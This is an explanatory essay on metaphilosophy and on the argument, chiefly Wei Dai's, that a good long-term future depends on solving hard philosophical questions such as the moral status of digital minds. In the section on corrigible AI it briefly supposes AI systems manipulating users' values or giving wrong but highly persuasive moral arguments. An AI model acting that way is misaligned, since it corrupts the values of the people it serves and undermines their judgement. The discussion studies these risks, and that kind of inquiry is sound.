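# Metaphilosophy and the claim that a good long-term future depends on answering moral and philosophical questions

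## The claim, its terms and its origins

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how its reasoning works and when we can trust its results. It is a small subject, and until recently few people outside philosophy departments had much reason to care about it. Since about 2010, a handful of philosophers and AI researchers have argued that it matters for how good the distant future will be. They think people this century may make irreversible decisions, some of which depend on hard moral and philosophical questions that humanity has no reliable way to answer.

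One such decision is whether to create digital minds. Suppose that a government can run a billion copies of a computer program that converses, makes plans and objects when someone proposes to delete it. If the copies can suffer and their owners treat them as equipment, the result could be misery on an unprecedented scale. If they cannot suffer, and the law nevertheless gives each of them a vote and a claim on resources, people will have handed over much of their wealth and power to things that have no welfare. Caution gives little guidance, because guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. Declining to run the copies also carries a risk, because if their lives would have been good, then on some moral views something of great value would be lost.

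Even if engineers told the government everything about how the program works, the question would remain. Some philosophers hold that the right organisation of information processing is enough for conscious experience, while others hold that it takes a living body. Even if they agreed on that, they would still have to say whether a thousand exact copies with the same experience count a thousand times or once, and whether deleting one copy harms anybody while the others keep running. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who worked on cryptography and digital currencies before he turned to these problems, raises a smaller question of the same kind in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). He asks whether our moral concern should extend to insects, or to programs that learn from rewards. Dai thinks philosophy is what people do when they notice that nothing they have learned covers such a question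 and feel confused.

### Philosophy, ethics, metaethics and metaphilosophy

The philosophy of mind covers whether a program can be conscious, and ethics covers whether it would be wrong to delete one of the copies. Metaethics is about what sort of question the ethical one is. For example, when two people disagree about the deletion, one of them might be mistaken about something, or they might merely want different things. Metaphilosophy is about how anyone could answer all three kinds of question by reasoning, and how they would know that the reasoning had worked.

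The philosopher Morris Lazerowitz claimed to have invented the English word "metaphilosophy" in 1940, and in 1970 he defined it as "the investigation of the nature of philosophy". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphilosophy* adopts his definition and takes it to cover what philosophy is, what it is for and how one should do it. The last of these matters most for the argument about the future. Jonathan Ichikawa, who edits PhilArchive's *Metaphilosophy* page, says the central questions include whether philosophers discover truths about the world or only clarify words and concepts, and how anyone can gain knowledge from an armchair.

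Philosophers disagree about how metaphilosophy relates to philosophy. Timothy Williamson regards it as more philosophy, with philosophy as its topic, and dislikes the word because "meta" suggests looking down from above. Nicholas Rescher thinks it relates to philosophy as philosophy relates to its own subject matter. The dispute matters because, if Williamson is right, anyone who wants a theory of philosophical reasoning has to find it using the very reasoning whose reliability is in doubt. Dai accepts this consequence. He writes in the discussion under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, so AI systems that are poor at philosophy probably could not do much of the work for us.

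For Dai, "solving" metaphilosophy means understanding how we do philosophy, or should do it, at least as well as we now understand what mathematicians and scientists do. Mathematicians who disagree about a theorem can ask for a proof, and they know what a proof is, but philosophers have no equivalent. Some readers doubt that there is anything to understand. One, replying to Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), complained that the concept is so broad that thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it. The same reader thought that there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences. Dai granted that this was "definitely a possibility" and wished that more people would study it.

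### Terms from ethics and from the study of AI

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. For a realist, if deleting the copies is wrong, it would be wrong even if every human approved. Anti-realists deny this. Some think that moral claims express approval or disapproval and are neither true nor false in the ordinary sense. Others think that moral claims are true relative to what a person or a society values, or would value after reflection. The problem of the digital minds remains under anti-realism, because an anti-realist can still be wrong about what she would value if she knew more and thought for longer.

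Many moral philosophers try to reach reflective equilibrium, a state in which their judgements about cases fit their general principles. John Rawls introduced the term in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). They start with judgements ("it is wrong to torture a dog") and principles ("only beings that can reason have rights"), and when these clash, they revise whichever seems less secure. Two careful people who start from different judgements may reach different equilibria, and they cannot use this method to decide which one to believe.

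Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral view is right, rather than about the facts. One proposal for handling it is to treat moral views somewhat like gambles, multiplying what is at stake on each view by one's confidence in it. Someone who gives a 5 percent chance to the view that the digital copies matter as much as people would then give a billion copies the same weight as 50 million people. The proposal is appealing because it lets people act before they settle which view is right. But they still have to choose the 5 percent and explain how to compare the size of a harm on one view with that of a benefit on another, and both are philosophical tasks.

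Lock-in is an event that makes it impossible or very difficult for people to change the values or institutions that govern them. A world government that could detect and stop every attempt at reform would be an example. The first settlement of other star systems might be another, if the first settlers could keep everyone else out. Lock-in can make a wrong answer to a moral or philosophical question permanent.

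The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. It matters to the argument because a superintelligent AI system, or the people who controlled it, might be able to bring about lock-in. By Bostrom's definition, such a system would also surpass us at philosophy. Dai, however, worries about a system or civilisation that is far ahead of us in science and engineering but no better than us at working out what to do with them.

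### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that the future depends on philosophy may mean any of three things.

- The weak claim: the answers to some philosophical questions greatly affect the future's value.
- The middle claim: we need a reliable way of reaching those answers before we take irreversible decisions.
- The strong claim: to have such a way, we must first understand philosophical reasoning itself.

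Each claim builds on the one before it, so a person can accept the earlier claims and reject the later ones. In the case of slavery, hardly anyone would deny that it mattered enormously how societies answered the question of whether one person may own another. The people who answered it correctly relied on religious convictions, pamphlets, the testimony of former slaves, and decades of argument in parliaments and churches, without a theory of philosophical reasoning. Someone who generalises from this history can fully accept the weak claim and reject the strong one.

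Defenders of the strong claim can reply that slavery lasted for thousands of years before its opponents prevailed, and that they could prevail only because slaveholders had never gained the power to make it permanent. If lock-in had happened in 1700, abolitionist arguments would have come too late. This is a good reason to accept the middle claim, but the strong claim also requires that no method short of a theory would be reliable enough. Physicists had reliable methods long before philosophers of science could give a decent account of them. This comparison gives critics of the strong claim only limited support, though, because a physicist with a wrong theory eventually makes a wrong prediction, and it is hard to name anything that would similarly expose a philosopher's wrong view of consciousness.

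Someone can also accept the weak claim without accepting the middle one. They might think that we can keep major decisions reversible, or that people with opposed moral views could divide the future in a way that suits all of them fairly well, so that nobody needs to find out who was right.

Even the weak claim is somewhat vague, because it depends heavily on what counts as a good future. William_S, commenting on Dai's 2019 post, pointed out that a "pretty good" future, with many happy descendants and no catastrophe, might require little philosophy, while the best available future might require a great deal. Dai conceded "a significant chance that we could just get lucky" and find that a pretty good future does not require solving very hard problems, but he thought it unwise to rely on that.

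Dai has not always defended the same claim. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) writes that a good long-term future appears to require right answers to many questions that are hard for us. He then lists five ways things might still go well, only one of which relies mainly on understanding philosophical reasoning. This is the middle claim, with some pessimism about achieving what it requires. Elsewhere he comes closer to the strong claim. In a reply about "viatopia", a proposed state of society from which people could steer towards a very good future without first settling what that future is, he wrote that the open problems seem to require at least a breakthrough in metaphilosophy. The breakthrough would have to show the right way to deliberate about values and be so convincing that everyone ended up agreeing with it, though he said he would welcome other ideas. This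 version of the claim is very demanding because it requires universal agreement as well as a correct theory, and the 2019 argument, even if sound, would not be enough to support it.

### Where the claim comes from

The idea that a society's fortunes depend on getting philosophy right is ancient. In the *Republic*, Plato argues that humanity will prosper only when philosophers become kings or kings become philosophers. The modern claim adds a deadline and the possibility of a permanent mistake.

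Academic metaphilosophy developed without any such concern. A journal devoted to it started in 1970, and its first issue described the field's central aim as explaining why philosophy has no uncontested claims or arguments. This is close to Dai's starting point, although the journal's founders were not thinking about AI. The subject remains marginal. In the encyclopedia entry *Metaphilosophy*, Cath describes a great deal of work on philosophical method since the late twentieth century but denies that metaphilosophy is a well-established field in the way epistemology is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are also few books on it.

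By his own account, Dai took up science at about the age of 10, the philosophy of science at 15, probability theory at 20 and decision theory at 25, each time to find out where the previous subject came from. At about 35 he concluded that decision theory comes from philosophers doing philosophy, and asked what doing philosophy was. In 2010 he published *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of reasoning and AI. He began by writing that to build an AI system that reliably acts for our good, people must solve either most of the outstanding problems of philosophy or metaphilosophy, and that they have decades in which to do it. He was not optimistic about either, and favoured metaphilosophy mainly because fewer people had tried it.

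Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought related questions to a much wider readership with *Superintelligence* (2014). He doubted that anyone could write down the correct values for a superintelligent system, and he discussed ways to have the system work them out for us. He also suggested that philosophers put aside some of the eternal questions for a while, since more capable successors could answer them better, and work on making sure there will be such successors. Someone who accepts the weak claim can follow this advice, but a believer in the strong claim would answer that work on metaphilosophy should not be postponed.

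In interviews in 2018, William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good), described a "long reflection" in which humanity would think through its values before doing anything irrevocable. Dai believes he got the idea of a reflection lasting thousands or millions of years from MacAskill's conversation with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, though he is unsure who first suggested it. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, included the long reflection in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival, as the stage after humanity has made itself safe from catastrophe.

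Dai set out his case most fully in posts published between the interviews and the book. In December 2018 he described two ways AI systems might corrupt human values, one deliberate and one accidental. On 10 February 2019 he published *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* and *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. In the second, he remarked that he had been making the argument since the early days of AI safety, apparently without much success. Four years later, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he asked why "virtually nobody else" works on the subject and described the views of four acquaintances. One expected to hand the questions over to digital copies of human minds, another had an unpublished solution but no time to write it up, and the other two thought the subject deserved attention but spent their time on something else. Four private conversations are weak evidence about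 a whole field, but nobody in the part of the discussion that followed pointed him to a research programme he had missed.

Interest has grown since then. In 2025 MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse published *Better Futures*, a series of essays for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very capable AI. They argue that humanity could survive and still miss most of the value the future might have held. In 2026 Moorhouse interviewed Dai for Forethought's podcast. They discussed whether we need to solve metaphilosophy before we can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future, and whether good institutions could make philosophical agreement unnecessary.

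Dai has become more pessimistic about people. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running collection of brief posts, he guesses that solving metaphilosophy could take at least several decades, judging by the pace of metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (July 2026), he objected that the phrase "long reflection" makes it sound as though humans lack only time to think. He argued that we are also bad at philosophy without noticing it, easy to manipulate, and prone to using morality to compete for status. He still has some hope because people have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on such things over very long periods, and might continue to if nobody gains the power to stop them.

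Ord replied that he agreed with so much of this that he saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing. But he was not sure how to make the underlying premise, that "humans are bad at philosophy", into a meaningful statement.

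## The argument from philosophical difficulty, premise by premise

In January 2019 the AI researcher Richard Ngo noticed at a conference on beneficial AI how much people's reasons for worrying about AI safety differed. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) he counted at least six, and thought a person could believe any one without believing the others. Dai replied with another, which he called the argument from philosophical difficulty, and in February he reposted the reply as a separate post.

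*The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* is only a few paragraphs long. Dai judges that something would probably go wrong with each of his five ways of getting the answers, but he leaves several steps of the argument unstated. A fuller version would run like this:

1. The value of the long-term future depends heavily on how people, or the AI systems they build, answer certain philosophical questions.
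2. These questions are hard for us.
3. Before anyone has answered them, people or AI systems may take decisions that depend on the answers and that nobody can reverse later.
4. Nothing in the default course of events will supply the answers in time.

Conclusion: people need to make a special effort, either to answer the questions or to find a reliable way of answering them.

### What Dai wrote and what the reconstruction adds

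Premises 1 and 2 are Dai's own, stated in a single sentence. He did not specify the questions in 2019, but he had in *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* (2013). There he imagined an AI system in charge of the universe's resources. It would need a complete moral philosophy to know which arrangements of matter are most valuable, and moral philosophy seems to depend on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics and aesthetics. To avoid making bad decisions forever, it would also need answers in decision theory, epistemology and the philosophy of mathematics, which together with the other fields make up most of philosophy. His list in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) includes the foundations of probability, the possibility of influencing universes much larger than ours, and how parties should bargain when they are unsure what follows from things they already know.

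Premise 1 is easier to accept for some of these questions than for others. Insurers have used probability for centuries while philosophers disagreed about what a probability is, so a wrong theory of probability may do little harm. But the argument needs only one question where the stakes are high and the answer is hard to find.

Premise 1 is the weak claim. Premise 2 matters because, if the questions were easy, someone could accept the weak claim and do nothing about it.

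Premise 3 goes beyond Dai's 2019 post, which never mentions irreversible decisions, although one of his routes to success requires people to stop and think before they colonise space. Without the premise, a critic could say that people will notice and correct their mistakes, as they have often done before. MacAskill worries about losing this ability. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that we know too little about the best possible future to aim directly at it, and that locking in our best guesses could make permanent some errors that we cannot yet see. But even a mistake that people later correct can be terrible, because a society that makes digital minds suffer for 500 years cannot undo that suffering by stopping.

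Dai would probably put premise 4 more cautiously. In 2013 he allowed that every superintelligent system might turn out to be good at philosophy, whatever its builders did, but he saw no way to be confident of this in advance. He gives a reason not to count on the default course of events, without predicting that it will fail. This weaker premise is enough for the argument, just as people can have good reason to fit smoke alarms even if they don't expect a fire.

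The conclusion also adds to Dai's argument. Dai ended by saying that philosophical difficulty makes the target for AI smaller than it would otherwise appear, which is a judgement about how hard the problem is. It has implications for what people should do only if their efforts would improve the odds. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point when he and Dai debated corrigible AI in the post's comments. Dai's best answer may be one he had given in 2013, when he said there was no strong evidence that understanding philosophical reasoning is beyond human ability, because so few people had tried.

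Together, the four premises support the middle claim, but they do not establish the strong one because they leave open which ways of getting the answers would work.

### Five routes to the answers

Dai listed three routes in 2013. By 2019 other people had suggested two more, which made him slightly more optimistic.

One route is to solve all the important philosophical problems in advance and program the solutions into an AI system. This requires right answers, justified confidence in them, and a way to express them in a form a machine can use. Dai adds in *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* that the designers would also have to anticipate every philosophical problem the system might face. If people in 1900 had programmed the best moral philosophy of their time into a machine that governed the world, it would probably have been no help in deciding whether two copies of a program are one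 person or two. Dai thinks we can foresee some problems, including those raised by copyable minds, but he asks what we might be missing.

Another route is to solve metaphilosophy, which for this purpose means understanding philosophical reasoning well enough to write it down as an algorithm. The AI system could then handle new problems as they arose, so its designers would not need to foresee them. In 2013 Dai thought this might be the most promising approach, although he saw no progress and no clear hint of how to proceed. He has since warned that people may be unable to solve problems of this kind soon enough without a long pause in AI development.

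Designers could also skip the theory and have the AI system learn philosophical reasoning from humans, or consult detailed simulations of human philosophers. This works only if the system also reasons well about questions its teachers never considered. Dai points out in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that a system trained on philosophers' writings would see their arguments but not how each argument changed the way they judged the next. Some designs would also be hard to test, because running the simulations would take enormous computing power. Dai feared that an AI system would have to become superhumanly powerful to get that much, before anyone had seen whether its philosophy was any good. One commenter suggested that humans could develop the simulations themselves and test them in the usual way. Dai replied that cruder AI based on the brain would probably arrive before accurate simulations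 did, so waiting for them would take too long.

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about AI systems learning to do philosophy, though he offers no guarantee. He agrees that the biggest obstacle is that people generally cannot verify answers to philosophical questions.

The long reflection would require much less engineering but far more cooperation from governments. Everyone would have to agree to stop technological progress after AI arrives and before space colonisation, and then keep to the agreement while people, perhaps with help from AI, worked on the problems. In the comments, Dai said we would fairly likely need at least a hundred years, and that strategically this might not be very different from needing thousands or millions, presumably because even a century-long halt would have to survive many changes of government.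 People would also have to remain capable of good reasoning throughout, and act on what they found.

The fifth route relies on corrigible AI, which accepts correction and follows its users' wishes instead of acting on its own view of the good. Some users care about getting philosophy right, and their AI systems would keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they had found the answers. This leads to a mostly good future only if there are enough such users, nobody's ignorance of philosophy can cause a disaster in the meantime, and the users' values are not corrupted. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Dai worries that even a helpful AI system might give its user a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Other people's systems might manipulate the user on purpose. Dai thinks attackers have an advantage, because they can easily check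 whether a target has adopted the intended values, while it is unclear how a defender could tell manipulation from useful discussion.

If understanding philosophical reasoning is the only way to tell them apart, then relying on corrigible AI depends on solving metaphilosophy after all. Dai has suggested that defence against AI-powered manipulation may require this. He also argues that without a theory of philosophical reasoning, nobody could be sure that systems that learn from humans had learned the right thing. These are his best arguments for moving from the middle claim to the strong one, but they don't rule out that people might answer the most urgent questions in advance, or reflect for a very long time, and succeed without ever being able to explain how they did it.

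### The odds that at least one route works

Someone could believe that each route will probably fail and still expect humanity to get the answers, because only one route has to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five routes has a 15 percent chance of working, independently of the others. The probability that all five fail is 0.85⁵, or about 0.44, so the chance that at least one works is about 56 percent.

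The chance that at least one route works is lower if the routes fail for the same reasons. Suppose that none of them can work unless the major powers stop racing to build more capable AI, that there is a 20 percent chance that they stop, and that each route has a 75 percent chance of working if they do. Each route still has a 15 percent chance overall (0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15), but the chance that at least one works is just under 20 percent. If the powers instead have a 50 percent chance of stopping, and each route has a 30 percent chance if they do, the chance that at least one works is about 42 percent. If all five routes succeed or fail together, it is 15 percent.

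Dai does not do this arithmetic, but most of the obstacles he names in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* affect more than one route. He mentions competitive pressures, difficulties with coordination, and "human safety problems", his term for the ways people's values and judgement can fail when they gain great power or face unfamiliar situations. Competition leaves philosophers less time to find answers or a theory, tempts developers to skip tests, and makes a worldwide halt harder to arrange. Manipulation could ruin both a long reflection and a plan that relies on users who care about philosophy. But the overlap is incomplete, since a small group could discover a good theory of philosophical reasoning without a treaty, and governments could agree to a halt without a theory. So if each route has a 15 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds seems to lie somewhere between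 15 and 56 percent.

How much the routes overlap also affects what people should work on. If the routes are independent, adding a sixth with a 15 percent chance of working would raise the overall chance of success from 56 to 62 percent. In the example where every route depends on ending the race, adding a sixth that also depends on it would barely change the chance of success. Raising the chance of ending the race from 20 to 30 percent would increase the chance of success by nearly 10 percentage points.

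### Whether the list shows only a lack of imagination

Shmi, a commenter with a background in physics, objected that when someone outside mathematics says there are only so many ways to do something, they have usually failed to imagine the others. Dai replied that he had claimed only that these were the ways he and others had come up with. He then asked whether, if people have worked on a problem for some time and found every plausible approach hard, that is evidence that the problem really is difficult.

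Shmi agreed that it was an indicator and gave the example of quantum gravity. After succeeding with electromagnetism and the weak interaction, physicists tried in the 1950s and 1960s to develop a quantum theory of gravity as well, but half a century later they had made very little progress. As a counterexample, Shmi said that Soviet physicists rejected a whole family of theories for years because of a mathematical inconsistency called the Landau pole. Other physicists worked around such problems, and one of those theories became the most precise in physics, although by Shmi's account it is still inconsistent. Shmi suspected that people could make adequate progress on AI in the same way, without resolving every philosophical difficulty. The comparison is less reassuring because physicists had measurements showing that their theory was good enough, and Shmi did not say what could take the place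 of those measurements.

The list was certainly incomplete, having grown from three routes to five in about six years, and readers of *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* soon proposed more. A commenter called greylag suggested that progress in AI might make hard philosophical problems much easier, as Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments had helped people think about cooperation, but added that this overlapped heavily with corrigible AI. Another proposed that people avoid acting on philosophical answers in irreversible ways. That resembles a long reflection with no fixed end, and it too would need nearly everyone to cooperate. A third hoped that scientists would take over the questions about consciousness and morality, as they had taken over many others that were once philosophical. This would be a new route, at least for questions that experiments can settle. The other two proposals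 do less to answer Dai, because they share the weaknesses of the routes he had already listed.

### A pretty good future and an optimal one

Dai's argument is much stronger if the aim is an optimal future, which realises as much value as the available resources allow, than if it is only William_S's "pretty good" one. *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* is explicitly about the optimal future. Dai asked what kind of AI system would minimise "astronomical waste", by which he meant falling far short of the best use of the universe. He regarded this as a very different problem from preventing a particular system from causing a disaster.

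Some readers had more modest aims. The commenter cousin_it would have been happy with an AI system that made people on Earth better off and left them the option of using the rest of the universe later. When asked how such a system would prevent people from squandering the universe's resources or running simulated hells, cousin_it answered that the system would need power over people but not over the whole universe. Another commenter leaned towards the view that reducing suffering matters most, and rejected avoiding astronomical waste as a goal. Dai replied that preventing suffering on an astronomical scale would require answers to the same philosophical questions.

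When William_S raised the distinction again in 2019, Dai gave an example of how we might get lucky. Influencing larger universes might turn out to be impossible or not worthwhile, and then people would lose nothing by never working out how to do it. William_S came to accept that neglecting philosophy risks losing a great deal of value, but not that efforts to reach a pretty good future are doomed without much more philosophy. Dai then said that value corruption could spoil even a modest future, and that he saw few ways to prevent it other than a lot more philosophical progress.

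This reply has some force. The problem of digital minds is another reason to think that a pretty good future needs some philosophy, because contented people could be wrong about whether the minds that serve them are suffering. Aiming lower therefore leaves people with fewer questions they must get right, but probably still includes some of the hard ones.

How much people would lose by aiming only for a pretty good future is itself a moral question. Dai told his critics in 2013 that he handles moral uncertainty by giving each moral view he takes seriously a share of his resources. He said he had written the post from the part of him that believes value can grow without limit, and he was far from certain that this part was right. If value levels off once there are enough happy people, a pretty good future may contain most of the value possible.

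## How much of the future's value depends on the answers

Dai's first premise doesn't specify how much value is at stake. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in *Better Futures* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), tries to estimate it. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives and are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, science still advances, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Most people would be delighted to leave such a world to their descendants. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that it may still fall far short of the best future humanity could achieve.

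Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value with gambles. Extinction counts as 0, and the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, counts as 1. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction, and any future worth more than that is mostly-great. So someone who values common-sense utopia at 0.1 has to believe that a 20 percent chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than getting that utopia for certain. This person doesn't have to believe that taking the gamble is permissible, since it could be wrong to risk other people's lives. The comparison is still hard to believe, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is strongly counterintuitive.

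### Questions a contented society could get wrong

Suppose the citizens of a rich and peaceful society own digital minds as people now own software. Even if the minds never suffer, they may be much worse off than they could have been, which matters a great deal if they vastly outnumber humans. If death is bad in itself, switching them off does enormous harm. If owning a being with moral status is wrong, it is wrong even when the being enjoys its work. But giving digital minds the vote is risky even if they have welfare, because their population can grow faster than the human one and they would soon be most of the voters. People who think human values are distinctively important might regard that outcome as the loss of almost everything worthwhile.

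Some of these losses would have causes other than philosophical mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with the right moral beliefs may not care enough to act on them, or may be outvoted. A correct theory of moral status would help only a society willing to act on it.

The loss may already be happening with animals. Tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries.

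Population ethics is the study of how to evaluate populations of different sizes. On the total view, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On critical-level views, each life contributes its wellbeing minus some positive critical level, so a life below that level makes things worse. Suppose a society can support either 1 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 2 each. On the total view, the smaller population is worth 100 billion units and the larger one 200 billion. With a critical level of 5, the smaller population is worth 95 billion and the larger one minus 300 billion. People who followed the wrong view might never notice, because the absence of other people doesn't make anyone who exists worse off.

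The length of lives matters too. A digital assistant that runs happily for ten minutes and then stops may never accumulate enough wellbeing to reach the critical level, so a future full of such assistants could be worse than an empty one. People are also unlikely to find a theory with no awkward consequences. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary that MacAskill and Moorhouse posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to proofs that no theory of population ethics can satisfy all of a set of principles that each seem obvious.

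Philosophers also disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is the quality of conscious experience. Others think it is getting what one wants, and others think that goods such as knowledge and friendship count as well. The disagreement rarely matters in practice today, because health, money and education help people on any of these accounts. But a civilisation that could design minds might fill the galaxy with beings that feel constant bliss and do nothing else. If hedonists are right, this could be close to the best possible use of the galaxy, and far better than a society of scholars and artists. But if friendship and understanding matter in themselves, it would be a tremendous waste. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the accounts to curves that pass through the same few points and then diverge widely, since philosophers have tested them only on the lives that humans lead.

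The future's value may also depend on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Some decision theorists think a person should consider only what her choice causes. Others think she should also consider what her choice indicates about the choices of beings who reason as she does, even if they are too far away to affect. On some theories of the second kind, civilisations that can never communicate could still engage in "acausal trade", in which each does something the other values because it predicts that the other will do the same. If such trade is possible, a civilisation that never tries it, or trades on bad terms, could lose a great deal.

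*Beyond Astronomical Waste* (Dai, 2018) takes this line of thought furthest. Its title refers to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, which argued that a vast number of happy lives go unlived for every year humanity delays colonising the universe, but concluded that safety matters more than speed. Dai looks for even more value outside our universe. If every mathematical structure exists, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed, computers in much bigger universes are probably simulating ours. Our descendants might search for those universes and find ways to influence them. They could exploit a flaw in the computer or in the psychology of whoever runs it, or the simulators might let them out of the simulation from kindness or a wish for company.

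Dai thinks people could very easily go wrong. They might never consider the possibility, miscalculate its worth, or fail to work out how to value the strange things in other universes. No experiment would reveal the error. He concludes that we should preserve and improve our civilisation's philosophical competence, and build AI systems that can correct their users' philosophical mistakes.

This is the largest loss anyone in the debate describes, and the most speculative. Dai is unsure whether his argument is a form of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing the wallet over. He replies that he wants people to get into a position where they can find out what to do, not to pay the mugger now. A reader who reviewed the essay favourably agreed that nobody with a 21st-century human brain should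 be trying to influence other universes.

Infinite worlds are a problem even for people who have no such ambitions. If the universe already contains infinitely many happy lives, adding a billion more leaves the total unchanged, so comparing totals gives no reason to add them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill list several further mistakes. A society might fill space with copies of one ideal life when variety matters, ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or let whoever arrives first take the resources of other star systems. It might also care less about people simply because they live later. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, a good life a thousand years from now counts for less than a hundred-millionth of one today. As with digital minds, caution often doesn't help. Leaving the galaxy as a nature reserve would satisfy some environmentalists, but people who think a planet full of good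 lives is better than bare rock would consider it a disaster.

### Williams on undetected wrongdoing

A long list of possible moral mistakes does not show that anyone will make them, but the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our society is probably committing at least one moral catastrophe. By this he means serious wrongdoing, like killing or enslaving people, that happens on a large scale and for which many members of society share responsibility.

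His first reason is that almost every society we know of oppressed people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, exploited foreigners or tortured prisoners. Williams suspects that many of the people responsible thought they were acting well. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Like them, we can see how far our values have improved but not how far they still have to go. Williams adds that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but his own parents grew up when racial segregation was taken for granted.

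His other reason is that society could be wrong in so many ways. Abortion might be as bad as murder. If it is not, our culture may wrongly pressure about a million American women a year into raising children they had not planned to have. If a pig is even a hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrongness of killing depends on consciousness, slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year in the United States is a catastrophe. Suppose someone is 95 percent confident that society is innocent on each of 15 such issues. If the issues are independent, the chance that it is innocent on all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent.

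Williams considers this estimate conservative, because a full list would be longer and some of the possible wrongs exclude each other. For example, we cannot be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently, so the chance that we are doing one or the other is higher than if the two errors were independent. He does not discuss errors that tend to occur together. If people consistently undervalue beings unlike themselves, they may be wrong about pigs, fish and digital minds all at once, which makes the chance of being wrong about at least one of them lower than the calculation implies. His historical argument does not depend on this calculation and is more convincing.

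Williams doubts that hedging against each possible wrong would work. He recommends faster intellectual progress, especially in ethics, and a society flexible enough to act on what it learns. He cites as a warning the Corwin Amendment, which the United States Congress passed in 1861 to try to prevent civil war. If the states had ratified it, the federal government would have lost the power to abolish slavery.

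Williams's conclusion is about wrongdoing, and a society can do something terrible without losing most of its value. A country of more than 300 million people might gravely wrong a million of them every year while most of the others lived well. Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow his term but use it for a large loss of value, whoever is responsible. They need a further argument to show that the future could lose most of its value through one mistake.

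### Value as a product of factors

If the future's value has ten equal parts, a society that fails completely on one of them keeps 90 percent of the value when the parts are added together and none when they are multiplied. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that multiplying is often the better model. Someone with money, friends and good health but severe depression may have a life much closer to the average than to the best. A future of happy and free clones might fall far short of the ideal if diversity matters.

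In their toy model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. The factors are independent, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. With ten factors, this is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, about 0.1 percent. The median is lower, about 0.006 percent, because a few very good futures pull the average up.

These figures compare each future with a perfect score on everything, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill define value by comparison with the best feasible future. In the ten-factor model, a future at the 99.99th percentile scores only about 0.11, so the average future is worth about 0.9 percent of the best feasible one. The same calculation for other numbers of factors gives these results:

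| Number of factors | Average product | Average as a share of the best feasible future | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 14% | 4% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.08% |

The result depends heavily on the number of factors, which nobody knows. The forum summary names 13 areas in which people could go wrong, but a critic could merge some of them, and others, such as whether we live in a simulation, may not matter. The even spread between 0 and 1 is also a guess. If each of ten factors averaged 0.9, their product would average about 0.35.

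The assumption that the factors are independent matters even more. If all ten rose and fell together, so that a society with 0.8 on one had 0.8 on all of them, the average product would be 1/11, or about 9 percent, although each factor would still average 0.5. In the discussion under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, Moorhouse notes that closer correlation can greatly improve the future's expected value without improving any single factor. There is some reason to expect correlation, because a society that reasons well about digital minds would probably reason well about population ethics too. This supports the middle claim, since a reliable method would improve many answers at once, and suggests that the model with independent factors underestimates the future's expected value.

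In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that if the future's value is extremely fragile, depending on a very large number of factors, society will still get many of them wrong whatever anyone does. An intervention that multiplied the future's value by ten might only raise it from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth. Shulman thought there was much more to gain in worlds where wealth, better reasoning and better bargaining lead people to get things right, provided that nobody disrupts the process, for example by setting up a permanent dictatorship. MacAskill replied that the objection works if there are 100 factors but perhaps not if there are five. He added that people could improve all the factors together, or supply the last one in a world that already had the others right. He agreed that worlds in which people converge on the right views deserve special attention.

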